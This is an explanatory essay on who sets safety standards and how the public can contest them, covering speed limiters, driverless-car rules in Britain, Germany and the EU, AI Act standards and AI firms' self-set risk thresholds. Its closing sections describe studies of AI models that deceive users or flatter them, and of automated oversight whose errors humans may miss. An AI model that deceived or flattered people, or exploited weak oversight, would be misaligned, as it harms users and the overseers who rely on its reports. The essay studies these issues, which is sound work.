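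This version suits the outvoted 40% better because they don't have to pretend that they wanted the limiter. Pettit later suggested that, under a fair system, people on the losing side should be able to regard the result as tough luck and not as the work of a will hostile to them. Drivers who lost a fair vote can see it that way if they have a real chance of getting the decision changed, but the immigrants, whose cars are the only ones with limiters, cannot. The nurse without a vote can also contest a standard if the courts and complaints offices are open to her.

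A rule that nobody can break is harder to contest, because courts often examine a law only after someone has broken it. Ontario charged a truck driver named Gene Michaud after an inspector found his speed limiter set to about 109 km/h, above the maximum of 105, and he argued in his defence that the rule was unconstitutional. In 2015 the Court of Appeal agreed that the limiter could sometimes put drivers in danger, but upheld the law because of its benefits to other people. If Michaud had been unable to change the setting, he could not have been charged and would not have had this chance to challenge the law. A country with fixed limiters would need to let drivers challenge the rule in court without first committing an offence.

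Drivers would also need to know which rule the car is enforcing. A limiter could show the limit, where it came from and whom to contact if it is wrong. Otherwise, a driver whose car slows to 30 on an open road can't tell whether the council changed the limit or the map has an error. Günther worries about a similar imbalance of information with personal limits, and adds that private companies may be a greater danger than the state. If a manufacturer could alter the limiter through a software update without public approval, drivers would be under the manufacturer's power even if the manufacturer never misused that power.

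A successful complaint has to change what the cars do. When a court cancels an unlawful speed limit, drivers can ignore the sign immediately, but a limiter keeps enforcing the limit until someone updates the map. Citizens have very little control over a standard that can be reversed in law but is built permanently into ten million cars. The law could set a deadline for corrections and require manufacturers to make limiters that they can adjust or switch off if the legislature changes its mind.

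None of this is fast enough in an emergency, so drivers would still need an override. Overrides also give their fellow citizens some of the information they would lose if compliance were perfect. If cars reported anonymous counts of overrides, a council could see that 400 drivers a month override the limiter on the same hill and send someone to find out why. Some may be in a hurry, but others may have found that 50 is too slow to overtake a tractor safely there.

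## How safety standards are set in practice

Whoever writes the standard for a fixed speed limiter has to decide how often it may enforce the wrong limit. A standard that allowed no errors would rule out every limiter, because signs fade, fall over and disappear behind trees. Engineers can measure how often a limiter gets the limit wrong, but they can't tell from that measurement alone whether an error on one street in a thousand is acceptable. That depends on how bad it is to hold a driver to 30 on an open road or let her do 50 past a school, and on how much people would pay to make such mistakes rarer.

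### A thousand deaths or 800

Standards for driverless cars raise the same question on a larger scale. Suppose that human drivers in one country kill one person per 100 million miles and drive 100 billion miles a year, so 1,000 people die each year. If driverless cars take over all of this driving, a standard of "as safe as the average driver" means accepting 1,000 deaths a year, and "20% safer" means accepting 800. Regulators can use crash data to check whether a car meets a standard, but they can't determine from the data alone which standard the country should choose.

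Neither figure shows how deaths are divided among road users. If 700 of the 1,000 victims used to be people in cars and 300 were pedestrians, a fleet could meet the stricter standard with 400 of each, which is 100 more pedestrian deaths than without automation. The total also depends on how far people travel. If driverless cars are so convenient that people travel 30% further, annual deaths will rise from 1,000 to 1,040 even if the cars are 20% safer per mile.

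Someone also has to decide how much proof of safety to require. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than one per 100 million miles. Requiring that much proof keeps dangerous cars off the road, but it also delays safe ones.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain chose a stricter benchmark for self-driving cars than the performance of the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles for judging these cars. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads than Britain would otherwise have. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the transport secretary can authorise any cars.

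Several people and bodies make decisions between the Act and the car's brakes:

| Step | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum level of safety | Parliament | Voters, at the next election |
| Statement of safety principles | Transport secretary | Anyone, in the consultation; either House, by refusing approval |
| Whether a type of car meets the principles | Transport secretary | People affected, if a court will hear them |
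| Whether a driverless taxi service may run in London | Transport secretary | Transport for London, by refusing consent |
| How the car brakes | The company's engineers | Transport secretary, by refusing authorisation or imposing sanctions |

The Department for Transport published the draft statement in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles*, which also recounts earlier disagreements about the benchmark. The official law reform bodies had proposed three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, and the average driver. Respondents all wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful driver as the benchmark, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

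The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the draft requires only an equivalent one. The department's reasons are that nobody has defined a higher standard in a way officials could measure, that a planned United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark, and that requiring more would delay cars that could save lives.

The argument about delay depends on how long the delay would be, which the department does not estimate. In the country with 1,000 deaths, cars that are 20% safer would save 200 lives a year. If the government waited three years for cars that are 50% safer, it would lose the 600 lives the earlier cars would have saved. The safer cars would then save 300 more lives a year than the earlier ones, making up for the loss in two years, but only if the earlier cars never improved. Since companies can update their software, the department probably has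 the stronger argument, as long as it raises the standard when the cars get better.

The draft contains no numerical target. The department says that British trials are too small to show whether cars meet one, which is plausible given the 300 million miles. The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying speed limits, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department expects cars that behave like careful drivers to make the roads safer. This is a reasonable assumption, but a car could pass every behavioural test and still make mistakes that no careful driver would make. The Act requires the government to monitor the cars' performance and publish a report every year, so it should eventually learn whether this happens.

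Under Principle 6, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This would help protect pedestrians, but the word "disproportionate" is open to interpretation. A manufacturer could argue that 100 extra pedestrian deaths are proportionate if 300 fewer people die in cars. A pedestrian would be right to reply that no increase in her risk is proportionate when other people get the benefit.

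Lawyers have also objected to the wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne wanted the principle to require "active steps" to minimise risk, because the draft only describes cars as "seeking to" minimise it. They also thought that being "considerate around" vulnerable people was a weaker requirement than the careful and competent standard itself.

The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the regulations can deal with it better. This matters to the man whose wife died under a driverless taxi, because he wants to know why the taxi did not stop. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology industry's trade body, techUK, asked for a public guide to which rules cover each concern the statement omits. The guide would at least show him which rules cover explainability.

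### Who took part

The Department for Transport asked for evidence in 2025, before drafting the statement. According to its summary, it received 80 responses, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals. Eleven came from safety and road user groups, nine from insurers and seven from developers or manufacturers. None came from disability groups or academic institutions. A few respondents asked for more democratic scrutiny.

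The Department for Transport also paid for more serious research into public opinion. For its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people attended six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. They questioned an expert, discussed road deaths and worked through driving scenarios. The share of those surveyed who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards.

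Many participants changed their minds after the organisers showed them a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average. This could show that people accept the standard once they understand it, but participants disagreed about how far above average it was. Some took the phrase to mean the top 5% of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers were careful and competent. The researchers concluded that the government should define the benchmark as the standard of the very best drivers. The draft statement describes it only as higher than average, so some participants may have approved a stricter standard than the one they will get.

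The workshops influenced the draft. Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as leaving space for cyclists, and the department cites this as a reason for basing its principles on behaviour. Participants also did not want companies to set their own standards or assess their own cars. When asked what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 people chose independent certification or audits, more than twice as many as chose any other kind. A sample this small can't show what the country thinks, but the workshops are fairly close to the debate that Brownsword's social licence requires.

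A separate survey suggests that the public may want self-driving cars to be safer than a competent and careful driver. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of respondents were willing to use a self-driving car that was as safe as such a driver, 56.5% if it was slightly safer, and only 3.7% if it was slightly less safe. These figures measure willingness to use the cars, not willingness to allow them on the road, and they don't show what pedestrians would accept.

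Local control is weaker. Londoners have been able to book self-driving taxis with a safety driver on board since 3 September 2026, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). Taxis without a safety driver would need a government permit and the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. But in the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), elected members complain that Transport for London has no say over testing, and they want the government to let it license these services. They also point out that the trial cars are not accessible to wheelchair users, a problem that representatives of disabled people could have raised at the start.

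The consultation on the draft statement of safety principles has closed, and the department is analysing the responses. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final statement should come before it in 2027.

### What German and EU law leave to manufacturers

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving is based on the crash rules of the country's ethics commission. The Act requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. Parliament kept the commission's ban on choosing victims by personal features, but not its general ban on offsetting victims against one another.

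A 2022 ordinance added that a car must not put its occupants' lives ahead of the lives of people outside it. This became known as the "Mercedes rule", because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would protect their occupants first.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 contains the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, including how they should behave in an emergency. The European Commission adopted it with the help of a committee of national officials, without a vote in the European Parliament. By contrast, Parliament did vote on the 2019 regulation that requires speed assistance in new cars, so elected representatives made the decision that matters most to a driver with a limiter, which was to let drivers override it.

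Neither the German Act nor the EU Regulation settles whether a car with failed brakes should swerve away from three people on a crossing and into a man on the pavement. The Regulation requires cars to "minimise risks" to occupants and other road users, but this could mean different things. Suppose each of the three people has a 20% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, and the man has a 50% chance if it swerves, so the expected number of deaths is 0.6 or 0.5. An engineer who wants the fewest expected deaths would make the car swerve, while one who wants to minimise the highest risk to any one person would keep it in its lane.

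A legislature has good reasons to leave this open. Such emergencies should be rare, a car may not be able to estimate these probabilities, and the ethics commission's members disagreed about some cases. In 2020 a group of experts advising the European Commission also declined to propose a solution and recommended involving the public.

But the car will do something when its brakes fail, so if the legislature sets no rule, the manufacturer decides what that is. German voters can try to change the Act, and people whose rights it affects can challenge it in the constitutional court. The man on the pavement would find it harder to object to the manufacturer's choice, because he may never learn what it was. A better law would require manufacturers to publish the rule their cars follow, even if legislators are not ready to choose one.

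### Who writes the details of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves much of its detail to private organisations. For example, it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, but does not specify how quickly they must be able to stop it. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write technical standards that fill in such details. A standard for software that sets variable speed limits on a motorway might specify how an operator can cancel a wrong limit.

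These standards are voluntary, but a company that follows a "harmonised standard", one the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow one has to show that it complies in another way, so most companies will probably follow the standards.

Experts, many of them from industry, write the drafts, and national standards bodies vote on them. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part but have no vote. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, but the Commission decides whether the objection succeeds.

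The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies would have to make value judgments about fundamental rights, although they have little experience with such rights and are barely subject to ordinary democratic controls. Defenders can reply that parliaments lack the time and knowledge to write test procedures. This is a good reason to let engineers decide how to measure a system's error rate, but not what rate the public should accept. Legislators could set that limit themselves.

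Until recently, people often had to pay even to read these standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards on toy safety, and it refused because of copyright. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading these four outweighed the reasons for refusing. The judgment makes it easier for people to object to a standard, because they can find out what it requires, but it doesn't give them a part in writing it.

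The AI standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. CEN and CENELEC then adopted emergency measures intended to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### AI companies that set their own limits

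Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, often called frontier models, have largely decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework in which they list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain threshold. Outsiders sometimes help test the models, but the company sets the threshold and normally decides whether a model has reached it.

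The company can also change its rules. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could therefore relax its own safeguards in response to a competitor.

The United States once relied on voluntary guidance for driverless cars too. Mercatus Center's *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World* defends that approach by arguing that technology changes faster than legislators can act, while officials can revise informal guidance quickly. Rapid change is a good reason to review standards often, but a weaker reason to let companies choose their own, because they profit from releasing a product sooner and other people bear some of the risk.

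Recent American laws mostly require companies to disclose their risk thresholds without setting them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has a law on audits. An auditor can check whether a company kept to its threshold, but if the company chose the threshold, a clean audit doesn't show that the risk was acceptable.

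In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

AI companies have also experimented with asking the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with, so they had some influence on the product. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on. The survey was also about how a chatbot should respond, which is a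 much easier question than how much risk of a catastrophe people would accept.

### When AI helps to regulate AI

All of these arrangements assume that people write the standards and judge whether machines meet them. Günther points out that this may not last. People could not use a steam engine to decide who should pay when one exploded, but they can use AI to help write rules for AI, apply them and check whether anyone has broken them. If they also use AI to regulate the AI that does this work, they then have to ask how to regulate that AI, and Günther says this regress could go on forever.

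Suppose Parliament approves the British principles, but officials need 100,000 test scenarios to apply them. One AI system writes the scenarios, a second assesses from recordings whether the car drove carefully, and a third checks those assessments for errors. Citizens have approved the words "careful and competent", but software now determines what they mean in specific situations, such as when a child is standing near a kerb.

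The regress ends wherever people judge something for themselves. Officials could ask a panel of citizens to watch 200 of the recordings, chosen at random. If the software had wrongly approved the car in 5% of all cases, the panel would almost certainly see at least one mistake. If it had done so in 0.5% of cases, there would be a 37% chance that the panel saw none. Checking a sample therefore works well for common errors but badly for rare ones, and only if the panel can recognise an error.

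AI safety research is already moving towards automation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI systems look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models, including deceiving users and telling them what they want to hear. The systems proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the models' scores on several safety tests without making them much less capable. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the systems had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

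The study also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because it compares their single attempts with the AI systems' best methods. Starting the AI systems with the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

People still decided which behaviours counted as failures and which tests to measure them with, much as a parliament chooses a safety standard and leaves engineers to meet it. The study therefore automated much of the work while people kept control of the goal. That control would be much weaker if AI systems also chose the tests, because people would then have to trust the systems' judgement about what counts as deception as well as how to reduce it.

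A more worrying possibility is that people keep formal control but can't tell when the work is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of safety research have no clear measure of success and are hard to supervise. Automated research could then look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the study of the ten failures does not test it because those failures all had public tests already. The argument suggests that people should be slowest to delegate the judgments that are hardest to check.

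Governments can also automate the analysis of public consultations. Department for Transport officials analysed the 80 responses to the call for evidence themselves. In 2025, the British government announced that an AI tool called Consult had helped to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Tools like this could let officials consult far more people. But if one summarised the public's views on how to regulate AI and left out an unusual objection from a wheelchair user, the minister might never learn of it.

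### Comparing the routes

The table scores each way of setting standards from 0 (very poor) to 3 (good), based on rough judgments. "Public reasons" means that the people who decide explain their reasons to everyone else. Participation is the public's part in making the standard, contestability is its power to challenge the standard, and reversibility is its power to get the standard changed, and the machines along with it.

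| Route | Public reasons | Participation | Contestability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British safety principles | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| German and EU rules for driverless cars | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmonised standards under the AI Act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI companies' own thresholds | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Britain scores well on giving public reasons because the department explained why it rejected the alternatives, including a numerical target. It loses a point for participation because few individuals and no disability groups responded to the call for evidence. German and EU car regulations lose points mainly because they leave manufacturers to set some rules themselves, and the public can't contest rules it has never seen.

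The British principles are easy to change. A revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so a government could respond quickly if the cars were hurting too many cyclists. It could also use the same procedure to weaken the principles while Parliament was distracted, although it could not go below the minimum in the Act without a new Act.

AI companies score 2 for public reasons because some explain their thresholds at length. They score 1 for reversibility because a legislature could replace those thresholds with its own. That might come too late for a model that a company has already released for anyone to download, because nobody can recall every copy, whereas a manufacturer can correct a limiter's map overnight.
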